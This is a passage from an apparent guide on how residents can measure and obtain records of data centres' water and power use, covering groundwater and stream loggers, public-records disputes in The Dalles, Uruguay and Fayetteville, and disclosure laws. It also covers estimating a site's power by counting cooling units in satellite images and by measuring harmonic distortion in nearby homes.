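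In the example, a control well 5 kilometres away still drops by 0.7 metres, so subtracting its reading would hide more than half of the effect on the well at 1 kilometre. A control well in a confined aquifer may have to be much farther away, or on the other side of a boundary that the cone cannot easily cross. Two-thirds of the year's drop comes in the first 30 days, so a group that installs its loggers a month after pumping begins will miss most of it.

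Loggers can also reduce the uncertainty. In the example, a well 100 metres from the pump drops 0.73 metres more than one at 1 kilometre. That difference depends only on the pumping rate and the transmissivity, so a drought that lowers both wells equally does not change it. A hydrologist who knows the transmissivity can use the two household wells to estimate how much the site is pumping, even if the operator publishes nothing.

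The usual way to find transmissivity is a pumping test, in which someone pumps one well at a steady rate and records the response in others. The Barton Springs/Edwards Aquifer Conservation District (2017), a groundwater regulator in Texas, uses such tests to judge whether a proposed well would cause unreasonable harm to other wells and springs. Residents should look closely at a developer's test. At Mount Shasta, California, consultants for a water-bottling company pumped a well for 72 hours and monitored seven others. Parker Groundwater, reviewing the work for a residents' group, objected that only three of the seven had responded adequately. A short test also shows only part of the long-term drop. In the worked example, three days of pumping would produce little more than a third of the year's drop.

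The formula assumes a uniform aquifer that extends indefinitely, with no river or rainfall refilling it. Sand and gravel aquifers sometimes come close to this, but Newton County lies in Georgia's Piedmont, where household wells usually draw from cracks in hard rock. Two wells 50 metres apart may tap different cracks, and only one may respond to pumping. This could explain why Chafin's well turns muddy while his neighbour's stays clear, whoever is to blame. In such places, measuring each well's response is more useful than calculating an average.

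### What a stream logger can pick up

Data centres usually send blowdown, the salty water drained from their cooling systems, to the sewer, so a logger in a nearby stream may not detect it. A logger can detect discharge from sites with a permit to release it straight into a river, and from construction sites that pump groundwater or muddy runoff into the nearest creek. A group can look up the permit first to find the outfall.

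Monitoring a stream requires two loggers that record temperature and conductivity, one upstream of the outfall as the control and one far enough downstream for the discharge to have mixed in. A depth logger gives the flow once someone has measured flow at several depths to find how the two are related. Flow matters because the same discharge has a much larger effect in a dry month.

A hypothetical stream carries 100 litres a second at 20°C, with a conductivity of 200 microsiemens per centimetre (µS/cm). An outfall adds 5 litres a second of blowdown at 30°C and 1,500 µS/cm. The mixed water is only about 0.5°C warmer than the stream was, but its conductivity rises by nearly a third, to 262 µS/cm. If a drought cuts the stream to 20 litres a second, the same outfall warms it by 2°C and more than doubles its conductivity. Warm water holds less oxygen, so fish face the greatest stress during droughts.

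Conductivity can also show roughly how much water a site uses. In the example, the stream's conductivity rises by 62 µS/cm, and blowdown is 1,300 µS/cm saltier than the upstream water. Dividing the first figure by the second gives blowdown's share of the downstream flow, about 4.8%, or 5 litres a second. If the local tap water measures 300 µS/cm, the towers have concentrated it about fivefold, so the site takes in roughly 25 litres a second (about 570,000 US gallons a day) and evaporates 20. The calculation works only if all the blowdown reaches the stream, and treatment chemicals that add salt would make the estimate too high. Road salt should affect both loggers if the road drains into the stream above them.

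Groundwater stays at nearly the same temperature all year, so a large discharge of it from dewatering cools a stream in summer and warms it in winter. The depth logger also shows extra flow on days without rain.

Test strips are cheaper but much less informative. The Izaak Walton League of America's *Data Centers* offers residents a kit of 25 nitrate strips and a kit of four salt strips for the League's Salt Watch programme. Nitrate is a poor marker for cooling water because it comes mainly from fertiliser, manure and sewage. If the towers made tap water with 1 milligram of nitrate per litre five times as concentrated, the outfall in the example would raise a stream that also had 1 milligram per litre to only 1.2, too small a change to detect by matching colours on a strip. Salt strips are more useful because blowdown is salty, but a strip dipped once a season will miss most discharges.

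Neither strips nor loggers identify the corrosion inhibitors, biocides, metals or PFAS (long-lasting industrial chemicals) that blowdown may contain. Detecting these requires laboratory analysis of samples, ideally taken when a logger shows a discharge is under way. Some contamination never reaches a stream. In March 2026 the utility in Cheyenne, Wyoming, revoked the discharge rights of a contractor at Meta's data centre after a rare bacterium, *Cupriavidus gilardii*, turned up in the wastewater system, where only the utility could take samples. The clean-up took months and shut down the city's supply of recycled water. Residents learned of the contamination only at the end of June, and of Meta's connection to it in July, according to *Hageman Demands Answers from Meta Over Data Center Water Contamination* (Office of Harriet Hageman, 2026).

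## Water meters, permits and the rules on access to them

Utilities already meter data centres' water use, and modern water and electricity meters often take a reading every hour. Neighbours don't have permission to see these readings, though they can estimate a data centre's water use from a stream logger.

In the United States, access depends first on who owns the utility. A city or county water department is a public body, so anyone can request its records under the state's public records law. Those laws generally do not cover private utilities, although these companies file some documents with regulators. A public utility can still refuse a request if an exemption applies, which for data centres is usually the one for trade secrets.

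### Google's water in The Dalles, Oregon

The best-documented test of that exemption took place in The Dalles, a small city on the Columbia River where Google runs several data centres. In September 2021 Mike Rogoway, a business reporter at The Oregonian, asked the city how much water it had supplied the year before to Design LLC, the name on Google's account. The city refused, calling the figure a trade secret. The county's district attorney ruled that the city had not proved its case and ordered it to release the figure.

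The city then sued Rogoway and the newspaper to keep the figure secret. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Google uses a lot of water in Oregon's city of The Dalles*, the mayor said Google "was concerned about competitors knowing how they cool their servers". WaterWatch's *Google's Water Use Soaring in the Dalles, Records Show* reports that Google paid more than $100,000 towards the city's legal costs. Google later changed its mind, and the city settled in December 2022.

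The settlement, which forms part of the Wasco County Circuit Court's *Stipulated General Judgment of Dismissal* (2022), required the city to release only a single total of the meter readings on all of Design LLC's accounts for each year from 2012 to 2021, and for later years on request. Anyone may ask for individual meter readings, but the city may still claim that they are trade secrets. The city also agreed to pay $53,173 for the newspaper's legal representation, and Google covered the payment.

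Google's Oregon data centres used 233.3 million gallons of water in 2019, 279.8 million in 2020 and 355.1 million in 2021, according to *We Now Know How Much Water Google's Oregon Data Centers Use* (Moss, 2022). The 2021 figure was 29% of the city's water. By 2025 the total was nearly 550 million gallons, almost 40% of the city's water, according to OregonLive's *More Oregon water for Google's data centers, more concern over secrecy* (2026). Disclosure did not reduce Google's water use, which has grown by more than half since 2021, the last year covered by the original release.

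The figures gave residents a way to check official statements. The Dalles wants to take more water from the Mount Hood forest, and its mayor says Google is not a factor, but the city's 2024 water plan sets aside at least a million gallons a day for an unnamed industrial user. OPB's *As Google's water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more* (2026) matched that amount to Google's use in the city, which would have been hard without the annual totals.

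Annual delivery totals also do not show how much water the site consumes or how much it uses on its peak day. The city delivered 355 million gallons in 2021, and Google (2023), in its own profile of the site, put consumption at almost 275 million. About 77% of the water therefore evaporated or otherwise did not return, a share residents can calculate only because Google chose to publish its consumption. The 2025 total averages 1.5 million gallons a day, so peak-day use would be 4.5 million gallons with a peaking factor of 3 and 15 million with a factor of 10.

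### Google's planned site in Uruguay

The dispute in The Dalles was about water Google had already used, while one in Uruguay was about a data centre that Google's parent, Alphabet, was planning. In July 2022 Daniel Pena, a researcher at the University of the Republic, asked the environment ministry how much water and electricity the centre would use. According to APC, an international network of civil society groups, the ministry extended its deadlines and then refused, citing commercial secrecy and its agreements with Alphabet.

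A court ordered the ministry to release the water figures. The ministry appealed, still claiming they were a trade secret, BNamericas' *Google's Uruguay datacenter plans running into water trouble* reported. The appeals court upheld the order and held that access to information about water and its use is a human right, APC reports. The court relied on the Escazú Agreement, a treaty on access to environmental information in Latin America and the Caribbean.

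Google's original plan for a data centre project in Uruguay called for 7.6 million litres (2 million gallons) of drinking water a day, as much as 55,000 people use at home. The figure became public as the country entered its worst drought in seven decades. Officials said Google was already revising the plan. In 2023 Google submitted a new design with one data centre instead of two and a third of the original capacity, according to BNamericas' *Uruguay approves reformulated Google datacenter project*. Akinade and colleagues say the company also switched from evaporative to air cooling, and attribute the change to the drought and public opposition.

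The released figure probably strengthened that opposition, but nobody can separate its effect from the drought's. The timing still mattered, because Pena asked before the ministry had approved construction, when changing the cooling system only meant redrawing plans, whereas in The Dalles the cooling towers were already running.

Reporters have since gone through the permit file for the revised project, which includes the environmental study, four rounds of questions from the ministry and the answers. The applicant is Eleanor Applications, according to the Pulitzer Center, an American organisation that supports journalism. Some questions remain unanswered because the ministry allowed the company to settle them once the data centre is running.

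### Unbilled water in Fayetteville, Georgia

In May 2026 newspapers reported that low water pressure had exposed unbilled water use at a 615-acre data centre campus that Quality Technology Services (QTS) is building in Fayetteville, south of Atlanta. *Georgia residents seethe over 30M gallons of missing water* (Skibell, 2026), the first detailed account, reports that the county water system investigated after residents of the Annelise Park subdivision noticed weak pressure in 2025. The utility found two large connections, one that its staff had not known about and another that was not linked to QTS's account. The county charged QTS $147,474 for more than 29 million gallons.

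The source was a letter that the water system's director, Vanessa Tigert, sent to QTS on 15 May 2025. James Clifton, a lawyer who was running for the county commission, obtained it through a records request almost a year later and posted it on Facebook.

Fayette County then changed its account. In *Facts about the QTS Fayetteville Data Center Campus Project*, published on 13 May 2026, it called the letter unclear and blamed a switch to smart meters, during which some meters had stayed on the old system. County administrator Steve Rapson told The Citizen (*Behind Fayette's QTS Water Controversy*) that staff had inspected the installation and wrongly believed the new system was reading the meter. Tigert had already conceded to Skibell that her staff might have known about the connections.

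The link with water pressure is weak. Rapson said the resident who complained had a problem with a private well, which the county's pipes do not supply. After the complaint, the county installed pressure monitors near Annelise Park and says it has found no fault since, but they did not measure the pressure in early 2025. A resident who suspects the same problem can screw a logging pressure gauge onto an outdoor tap and compare the readings with those from a house on another main.

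The unbilled water is well documented, and the evidence was public before Tigert sent the letter. Fayette County's *Water Committee Agenda* (2025), for a meeting on 14 May 2025, lists the system's 25 largest customers in April, with QTS at the top at 30,195,982 gallons. According to a footnote, the county had billed QTS retrospectively for use on two meters "not captured since 07.2024". It also gives the company's name, street address and bill. The list attracted little attention until the letter appeared on Facebook.

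The documents do not show clearly how fast QTS was using the water. Tigert thought the bill covered about four months, which would mean roughly 250,000 gallons a day, or 1.4% of what the county produces. The footnote implies about nine months, which would mean 110,000 gallons a day, or 0.6%. Rapson said a reading of about 15 million gallons covered six months. Some residents thought the total billed was a single month's use, which would have been a million gallons a day.

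At the $6.46 per 1,000 gallons that the county says it charged, the $147,474 bill covers about 23 million gallons, not 29 million. QTS may have paid for some of the water separately, but the published records do not show this.

QTS says it used the water for construction, including concrete, dust control and truck washing, and that its completed buildings have closed-loop cooling. If so, each will use about as much water as four households. The site will be a good test of such promises if the county keeps publishing its list after construction ends in three to five years.

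The county did not fine QTS. "They're our largest customer, and we have to be partners," Tigert told Skibell. QTS brings the water system almost $500,000 a year during construction, so the body that reads the meter has a financial reason to avoid a dispute with the company.

### Three Illinois sites and a ladder of data quality

Sultana and Ahmed wanted to know how far an outsider could get with public records alone. They chose three Illinois projects that had generated many public documents and graded the evidence on each site's water use. Their ladder has five levels:

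| Level | What exists | Illinois example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No public data | CyrusOne in Sangamon County, apart from a stated cooling method |
| 1 | The operator's projection, which nobody enforces | Yorkville's early figures |
| 2 | A cap with contractual penalties but no independent metering | Yorkville now |
| 3 | A utility meter that verifies the cap, with totals undisclosed | Meta in DeKalb |
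| 4 | Direct access to readings for an independent auditor under contract | None |

Yorkville's Project Cardinal, a planned campus of 14 buildings on 1,000 acres, shows how unreliable projections of water use can be. The developers first expected to use 500,000 gallons a day. A September 2025 filing gave a figure of 310,000, and a presentation to the city council the next month gave 350,000. By July 2026 the developers had switched to air cooling with a closed loop and expected to use 42,500, less than a tenth of the first figure. This change was in the developers' favour, but nothing in the early documents would have prevented an underestimate.

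Yorkville's contract now imposes penalties if the site uses more than 71,400 gallons on any single day. This is a better safeguard than a yearly limit because it restricts peak use. The city needs daily readings to enforce the daily limit, and publishing them would add very little cost.

In DeKalb, city staff read the meter at Meta's data centre, as they do for every other customer, and check the reading against a cap of 200,000 gallons a day. Sultana and Ahmed rate this as the best of the three arrangements. They contradict themselves on what Meta publishes, saying in one place that it gives only company-wide water totals and in another that it reports annual withdrawals for each site. Either way, DeKalb residents do not get the city's readings.

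In April 2026, after months of hearings, the Sangamon County board approved CyrusOne's 600 MW data centre by 17 votes to 10. Residents can look up how each board member voted, but not how much water the site may take, because the developer had announced only that it intended to use closed-loop cooling. The board had no enforceable figure for water use when it approved the project.

The ladder is useful for comparing sites, but it combines whether someone independent has checked a number with whether neighbours can see it. At level 4 an auditor sees everything, but residents might still receive only a score. The Dalles has no obvious place on the ladder, because the totals come from the city's own meters and the public can see them, but only once a year. A residents' group bargaining over a new site should ask for independent checking and public access separately.

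### How the figures stay hidden

Non-disclosure agreements are the best-known barrier to access. A developer asks local officials to sign one before it reveals its plans, and most Virginia localities with data centres have signed one. In most American states, a promise of secrecy cannot by itself exempt a record from the public records law. But the agreement often obliges officials to warn the company about a records request, which gives the company time to object, and it discourages officials from discussing the project at all.

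The usual objection to releasing the figures is that they are a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. In The Dalles, the district attorney put the burden of proof on the city, which could not meet it. The Oregonian still waited more than a year, even with a press freedom organisation's support, and a resident without a lawyer may give up after the first refusal.

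Some states also protect utility customers' privacy. California's public records law lets a local utility withhold a customer's usage unless the utility decides that the public interest in disclosure clearly outweighs the interest in secrecy. Legislators wrote such rules with households in mind, since a home's water use can show when the owners are away. The wording can also cover a company that uses more water than a whole neighbourhood.

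Company-wide totals also hide the water use of individual sites. A large operator uses billions of gallons a year, so an extra 100 million gallons in one small city barely changes the total. The company can report improving efficiency overall while its demand on one reservoir doubles.

Water records may not carry the data centre company's name. Google used the name Design LLC in The Dalles and Eleanor Applications in Uruguay. The QTS campus had the code name Project Excalibur, according to Fortune. A resident who asks for "Google's water records" may truthfully be told that none exist. It is safer to ask for the twenty largest customers by volume, with the name and address on each account, which is close to what Fayette County's committee receives.

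Texas planners seeking figures on data centres' water use in 2026 found that the state had no complete list of operators to contact (Martin, 2026, *There's No Comprehensive Mailing List for All Texas Data Center Operators*). *The Intersection of Data Center Development, Water Availability, and Environmental Justice* (Stewart-Frey, Guingona and colleagues, 2026) mapped California's data centres but found neither planning documents nor cooling details for the vast majority. Part of the reason is that some projects avoid a full environmental review, so nobody writes the document that a resident would request.

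### Tools that gather the records

Several groups have tried to put the scattered records in one place. Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues built EJAI at the University of North Carolina (*EJAI*, 2026). It combines a map of data centres and county statistics with an AI chatbot that cites its sources. A resident of Orange County can ask how a data centre might affect water bills and get an answer with references and a note on what evidence is missing.

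In a test of 21 questions, the documents that the software retrieved supported 126 of its 128 factual claims. The software also acknowledged missing evidence in 32 of 33 cases. When fifteen participants prepared for a simulated town meeting, some checked the chatbot's claims but accepted the map's statistics as official. In an earlier trial with ten people, those who had only a map and documents filled gaps with assumptions, while those who also had a chatbot rarely checked its answers.

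The bigger limitation is the source material. Of the 107 documents in the collection, 77 are company reports and disclosures. The statistics cover whole counties, and water-use figures for a single site are often unavailable. Software cannot retrieve a meter reading that a utility has not released, so such a tool may be most useful for producing a precise list of what to request.

### American law in December 2026

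A University of Colorado review reports that the EPA declared in June 2026 that it would not set national standards for data centres, and describes the resulting state laws as a patchwork. E&E News' *States push to end secrecy over data center water use* found that lawmakers in at least eight states introduced bills in 2025 to make data centres report their water use. The bills in New Jersey and California passed both chambers, but the governors vetoed them.

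Both states reversed course within a year. These are the main results so far:

| State | Measure | Outcome | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | AB 93 | Vetoed, October 2025 | Reporting of water use |
| California | AB 2619 | Enacted, September 2026 | Water estimates for the supplier before licensing |
| California | AB 2469 | Enacted, September 2026 | Water assessments before a local permit |
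| Illinois | POWER Act | Failed, 2026 | Quarterly water reports, renewable energy |
| Nebraska | LB 1010 | Enacted, 2026 | Reporting of resource use |
| New Jersey | SB 4293 | Vetoed, 2025 | Reporting of water and energy use |
| New Jersey | New reporting law | Enacted, 2026 | Reports twice a year, including peak daily water use |
| Virginia | New regulations | Adopted, 2026 | Stricter reporting of water use |

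On paper, New Jersey's law is the most useful for neighbours because it covers peak daily water use. Operators must report that figure to the state's Board of Public Utilities, along with their total energy use, the energy used for cooling and computing, their water sources and their backup power supplies (Nieto-Munoz, 2026, *New NJ law requires data centers to report water and energy use*). Virginia, the state with the most data centres, has also strengthened its rules on reporting water use (Larsen, 2026, *New regulations beef up data centers' required water use reporting in Virginia*). The National Conference of State Legislatures (2026) lists the Nebraska law.

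California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said he vetoed the 2025 bill because he was reluctant to impose rigid reporting rules on the industry without knowing their full effect on businesses and consumers. He signed a separate bill on data centres' energy use at the same time, as the law firm Hanson Bridgett noted in *California Governor Vetoes Proposed Data Center Law Relating to Water Supply*. In September 2026 he signed seven data centre bills amid a growing public backlash, according to CalMatters' *Newsom clamps down on California data centers as voters turn against* (2026).

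Two of the seven laws concern water. AB 2619 requires an operator to give its water supplier an estimate of its water use before applying for a business licence or permit, according to CalMatters' *AB 2619* (2026). A March draft required the estimate to cover the busiest day, the busiest month and an average year, and made it perjury to give false figures, according to Caltech's *State Legislative Proposals on Reporting on the Water Use of Data Centers* (2026). GovBuddy's *AB 2469* (2026) explains that the other law requires cities and counties to consider water scarcity before they approve a site, and applicants to supply a drought plan.

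Kiparsky (2026), in *Next steps towards clarity on data center water use*, calls the two bills great progress but is already looking for improvements. While they were pending, Kiparsky had described them as necessary but not sufficient, according to CalMatters' *Newsom vetoed a data center water bill last year* (2026). One reason, as Yorkville shows, is that an estimate made before licensing may differ greatly from the water a site eventually uses, and only later readings can reveal the difference. A stronger proposal, AB 1577, would require data centres of 500 kilowatts or more to submit operating data every month, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

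Few legislatures have dealt with non-disclosure agreements directly. A Georgia bill, SB 421, would stop local governments from signing agreements that prevent utilities from disclosing a data centre's energy and water use. Its sponsors introduced it after a records request produced documents with the water figures blacked out, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Such a ban would remove one excuse for withholding the figures but leave the trade-secret and privacy exemptions in place.

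In most states, private power companies need approval from a public utility commission to build a power station and, often, to offer a large customer a special rate. The application goes into a public docket. Even when the utility blacks out the customer's name and price, the remaining pages often show how many megawatts it expects to supply and from what date. A group that joins the case as a party can usually read the confidential version if it promises not to publish it. Municipal and cooperative utilities mostly fall outside this system.

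The Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, began pilot surveys of data centres' energy use in 2026. The surveys should improve national estimates, but the agency normally publishes results from its surveys of energy users as totals that do not identify anyone. It also has reason to be cautious, because an industry group and a mining company sued after it used an emergency procedure in 2024 to order cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use. The agency dropped that survey and agreed to destroy the data it had received.

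### Europe's register and two treaties

The European Union has gone further than any American state in collecting data. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive covers data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power. Under a 2024 European Commission regulation, their operators report every year to a European database. The figures include energy use, total water intake, the share of that water fit for drinking, and reused heat.

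Neighbours cannot look up an individual site in the EU database. The regulation requires the Commission and national governments to keep each data centre's figures confidential, on the grounds that they affect the owner's commercial interests, and to publish only national and EU totals. The directive obliges operators to make some information about each site public, including its water use, but exempts trade secrets. How much residents can find out therefore depends on how much the operator claims as secret and whether anyone challenges the claim.

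The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty that covers most of Europe, lets anyone ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason. The authority may refuse in order to protect commercial confidentiality, but it must interpret that exception narrowly and weigh the public interest in disclosure. These requirements are hard to reconcile with a rule that makes every site's figures confidential in advance.

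The treaty gives the public the strongest right to information on emissions, which authorities must disclose even when it is commercially sensitive. That probably favours requests about generator exhaust or discharged cooling water over requests about the water a site takes in. The Windrush campaigners obtained their flow records under English rules that put the treaty into national law. The water companies that supply data centres hold similar records.

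The Escazú Agreement, which came into force in 2021, creates comparable rights in the Latin American and Caribbean countries that have ratified it. The Uruguayan judgment shows that a court can use the agreement to override a claim of commercial secrecy before a project is built. The United States is party to neither treaty, so American residents depend on state law.

### Do operators have a good reason for secrecy?

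Operators' main commercial argument is that water use reveals how a site works. The argument has some merit. Someone with a site's daily water and electricity use and local weather records could estimate how efficiently it cools its servers and how busy they are. Data from a company that rents space to other firms might also reveal a tenant's growth.

Experience with disclosing annual totals counts against the argument. After the settlement in The Dalles, Google told the Associated Press that it would no longer treat water use at any of its American sites as a trade secret. It has kept building in The Dalles, with one new data centre building in 2025 and another due in 2026. Google's own profile of the site advertises the efficiency of its water cooling and gives an energy overhead of 6% for the second campus. The city had gone to court to protect this sort of detail.

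Publishing monthly figures does not seem to cause trouble either. The Iowa water works already publishes a data centre's monthly use, and Fayette County's list gives the address and the diameter of the meters at the QTS campus. The City of Hillsboro, Oregon, publishes a combined figure for its data centres, about 111 million gallons, or 3.4% of its industrial demand. A combined figure protects each operator but would not help someone worried about a particular site.

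None of these places publishes daily readings, so their experience cannot show that publishing them would be harmless. Publishing the readings a few weeks late would deal with most of the risk, because a competitor learns much less from last month's use than from this morning's. A town planning its treatment plant can wait that long.

The security argument is stronger for drawings of pipes, valve locations and details of backup power, which could help a saboteur, than for monthly water volumes, which would not help one. A site of several hundred acres is in any case visible from the road and in satellite images, which outsiders already use to estimate its power use. A utility can release the volumes with the drawings blacked out.

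One group opposing California's bills argued that existing law already gives water agencies the information they need to judge whether they can supply a new data centre, the trade publication GovTech reported. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, replied that the state's oversight consists of overlapping rules with large gaps. Even if the group is right, an agency can have this information without the public seeing it. Fayette County knew by May 2025 that it had missed months of QTS's water use, but most residents heard about it only a year later.

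Another objection is that raw figures can mislead. In the Fayetteville dispute, residents mistook a bill covering many months for a single month's use. The remedy is to publish the dates each figure covers and the reason for any correction, since secrecy made the confusion worse.

### A disclosure rule for each site

A council, a utility or a state could require the following from every data centre above a set size, such as the 500 kilowatts used in the EU:

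| Figure | Who reads it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Water delivered, with drinking water, recycled water and the site's own wells listed separately | Water utility, or the groundwater agency for wells | Daily |
| Water sent to the sewer or a river | Sewer utility or the agency that issued the discharge permit | Daily |
| Electricity used, and the highest demand in any hour | Power utility | Hourly |
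| Hours that each generator or turbine ran | Operator's log, which the air regulator inspects | Every run |

The water utility would publish daily water figures within 30 days of the end of each month, as a file anyone can download from its website without a request. The other bodies would send their figures to the same page, with electricity reduced to a monthly total and a monthly peak. The page would also show the most water and power the site may take, so that readers could see how close its busiest day came to the limit. Subtracting the water sent to the sewer from the water delivered gives a fair estimate of consumption. With that estimate, residents of The Dalles would not have had to rely on Google's own figure.

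Each entry needs the operator's legal name, its parent company, the site's address and the dates covered. Reporting should start with the first construction connection, because that is when Fayetteville's figures went wrong and when dewatering can affect nearby wells.

The council should appoint an independent tester, paid by the operator, so that the utility is not the only one checking its work. The tester would check the meters once a year and compare a sample of readings with the bills. The tester's report would go on the same page. This arrangement uses the contractual access of Sultana and Ahmed's fourth level but also lets neighbours see the data.

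The simplest place for the rule is the water service agreement or the zoning approval, which a town controls before it commits to anything. There, the operator would agree to publication and give up any claim that these figures are confidential. This would avoid most disputes over trade secrets and customer privacy. The document should also include a term that no non-disclosure agreement covers the figures. Daily penalties like Yorkville's would give the operator a reason to stay within its limit.

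*Protect Your Water from Data Centers and Large Industrial Projects* (Horwitt and Raffensperger, 2026) offers a model local ordinance that towns can adapt. An ordinance would also bind future developers, whereas a contract covers one site. A town has less leverage over a data centre that already operates without such terms, but it can seek them whenever the operator asks for more water, approval for a new building or a renewed permit.

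## Power and land: estimates from outside the fence

Few places have a disclosure rule like this, so people usually have to estimate how much power a data centre uses. Nearly all the electricity leaves the site as heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where a satellite can photograph it. Satellites also record how much land a builder clears and how hot the new surfaces get.

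### Power from a count of fans

Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a free database of the largest AI data centres, gives the fullest public account of the method in its *Methodology*. Its staff learn of a site from news reports, company announcements, social media posts or other databases, then look for it in satellite images. Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 show when land clearing starts, but counting the fans on one cooling unit requires a commercial image with pixels of 30 centimetres or less.

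A statistical model converts the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area into the heat that one unit can remove. Epoch AI fitted the model to manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of products. Two formulas then give the power:

**Computing power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

**Total power = computing power × peak PUE**

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies, which the cooling system must also remove. Peak PUE is the site's total power capacity divided by its computing capacity. Epoch AI uses a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has better information.

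An image of a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit document lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, or about 212 MW using the industry's standard conversion.

Epoch AI has only two checks of its estimates against a known cooling capacity, and both estimates were almost exactly right. Its estimates were 77% to 118% of less direct figures, such as the power implied by the number of chips on a site. The analysts had adjusted the model using these same figures, so the range probably understates the model's error. Based on manufacturers' specifications, a cooling unit's real capacity could be as little as half the estimate or as much as double. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth,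 so an estimate of 100 MW means roughly 71 to 140 MW.

Air permits provide a separate estimate of a site's power use. Backup diesel generators normally need a permit, which lists how many there are and how much power each produces. Operators often buy enough generators to run the whole site, but the largest AI sites increasingly have far fewer. For the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six sources, which gave 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW.

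Mistaking one kind of cooling unit for another can make the estimate badly wrong. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts first applied their cooling-tower formula to what were air-cooled condensers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The method does not work at all for Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside.

Many sites under 100 MW are missing from the database, so their neighbours would have to do the counting themselves, with little help in reading the images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to read them, and that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its own model to companies.

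### A hundred chillers

Suppose a residents' group counts 100 air-cooled chillers beside a data centre. According to the manufacturer's data sheet, each can remove 1.5 MW of heat, and the group assumes a fifth are spares. The other 80 can remove 120 MW, so the site can draw roughly that much power.

This estimate depends on several things that the image does not show:

| Change to the example | Estimated power |
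|---|---|
| None | 120 MW |
| No chillers are spares | 150 MW |
| A third are spares | 100 MW |
| Each chiller removes only 0.75 MW | 60 MW |
| Each chiller removes 3 MW | 240 MW |
| The chillers' own electricity is included | about 150 MW |
| Servers fill only half the building | about 60 MW |

The electricity that the chillers' compressors and fans use also ends up as heat in the outside air, on top of the 1.5 MW of heat that each chiller removes from the building. A typical chiller uses about 1 MW of electricity for every 4 MW of heat it removes, so removing 120 MW adds about 30 MW.

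The last row is the hardest to check, because a count of chillers indicates the most power a site can use, not how much it is using. Companies often take months or years to fill a building with servers. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to check whether a site is operating, and campaigners in Memphis used thermal images to check whether gas turbines were running.

Even with an error this large, the count can reveal a big discrepancy. Counting 100 chillers would be a good reason to ask for an explanation if the developer had told the council that the site would need 50 MW, but the count could not show whether a figure of 100 MW was true. Comparing two dates is more reliable, since an error in the capacity of each chiller affects both totals in the same proportion. If the group counts 120 identical chillers the next year, the site's cooling capacity has grown by 20%.

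The image also shows how the site gets rid of its heat. A row of cooling towers means the site evaporates water, even if the operator advertises a closed loop.

### Distorted power in nearby homes

Mains electricity in the United States alternates 60 times a second in a smooth wave. Equipment that draws current in pulses, including computer power supplies, adds smaller waves at multiples of that frequency, called harmonics. Total harmonic distortion is the combined voltage of these harmonics (the square root of the sum of their squares) divided by the voltage of the main wave. In a 120-volt home, 8% distortion means 9.6 volts of harmonics. Sustained distortion above 8% can overheat electronics and wear out the motors in refrigerators and air conditioners.

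The Maryland company Whisker Labs makes Ting, a plug-in sensor that warns households of dangerous wiring and also measures harmonic distortion. In 2024 Bloomberg journalists combined Ting readings with a market research firm's data on data centre locations. The analysis used about 770,000 sensors and ran from February to October, according to heise online's *AI energy hunger*. CleanTechnica's *Demand for Power at Data Centers is Disrupting Harmonics* (2024) reported that more than half of the homes with the worst distortion were within 20 miles of significant data centre activity.

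A circle with a 20-mile radius covers more than 1,250 square miles, enough for most of a city, so many homes with clean power must also lie within 20 miles of a data centre. The share of homes with poor power quality that are this close means little without the share of all homes that are equally close.

The county figures are better evidence. In the average county, about 1.7% of sensors had at least one monthly distortion reading above 8%. In Loudoun County, Virginia, the share was four times as high. In neighbouring Prince William County, it was about 6% of 1,100 sensors, or some 66 homes, nearly all within 7 miles of significant data centre activity. The highest reading there was 12.9%. In York County, more than 80 miles from the nearest major data centres, distortion averaged less than 3%.

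The utilities rejected the findings. Commonwealth Edison (ComEd), which serves the Chicago area, said that a device inside a home does not directly measure harmonics on the grid and that its own data contradicted Whisker Labs' results, but it would not share those data with Bloomberg. Dominion Energy, which supplies much of Northern Virginia's data centre cluster, said that its 200 monitors showed distortion within industry standards, apart from a few brief episodes when new equipment came online. It added that most new data centres have their own substation, which isolates them from the lines serving homes.

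ComEd's reply looks weaker in light of *Direct Testimony of Daniel Ashbaugh* (2025), which describes what the company can measure. Ashbaugh, an engineer on the staff of the Illinois utility regulator, used ComEd's answers to the regulator's questions. The company had one power-quality meter, on a single line. Most of its other grid sensors do not measure harmonic distortion, and its customers' smart meters do so only when staff trigger them by hand. Ashbaugh recommended that ComEd report distortion every year from 2028. The regulator has since approved a measure for tracking power quality, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Illinois Regulators Center Affordability for Customers in Landmark Utility Decisions*.

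ComEd's lack of data does not prove that data centres cause the distortion. A fault or an appliance inside the home can also cause it, although Bloomberg usually found several sensors with bad readings in the same area, which suggests a problem on the grid. About 70% of the affected homes are in ten utility territories, according to Energy Connects' *Chicago Is Worst Area in the US for ‘Distorted’ Power Supplies*. These include Denver, Boulder and Seattle, none of which has a data centre cluster like Loudoun's. Whisker Labs itself says solar panels, electric cars and home batteries are putting new stress on the grid. It also has a commercial interest in the subject.

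*The Cloud Next Door* (Ngata, Bashir and colleagues, 2025), a study of Northern Virginia, also reports that distortion tends to peak at night, when data centres account for more of the load. This pattern would be more persuasive if someone had recorded it before and after a site opened. A group could do this by putting sensors in ten homes supplied by the same substation as a planned site and in ten supplied by another, at least a few months before the site connects. Which lines the homes share matters more than how far they are from the site.

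### Wholesale prices and household bills

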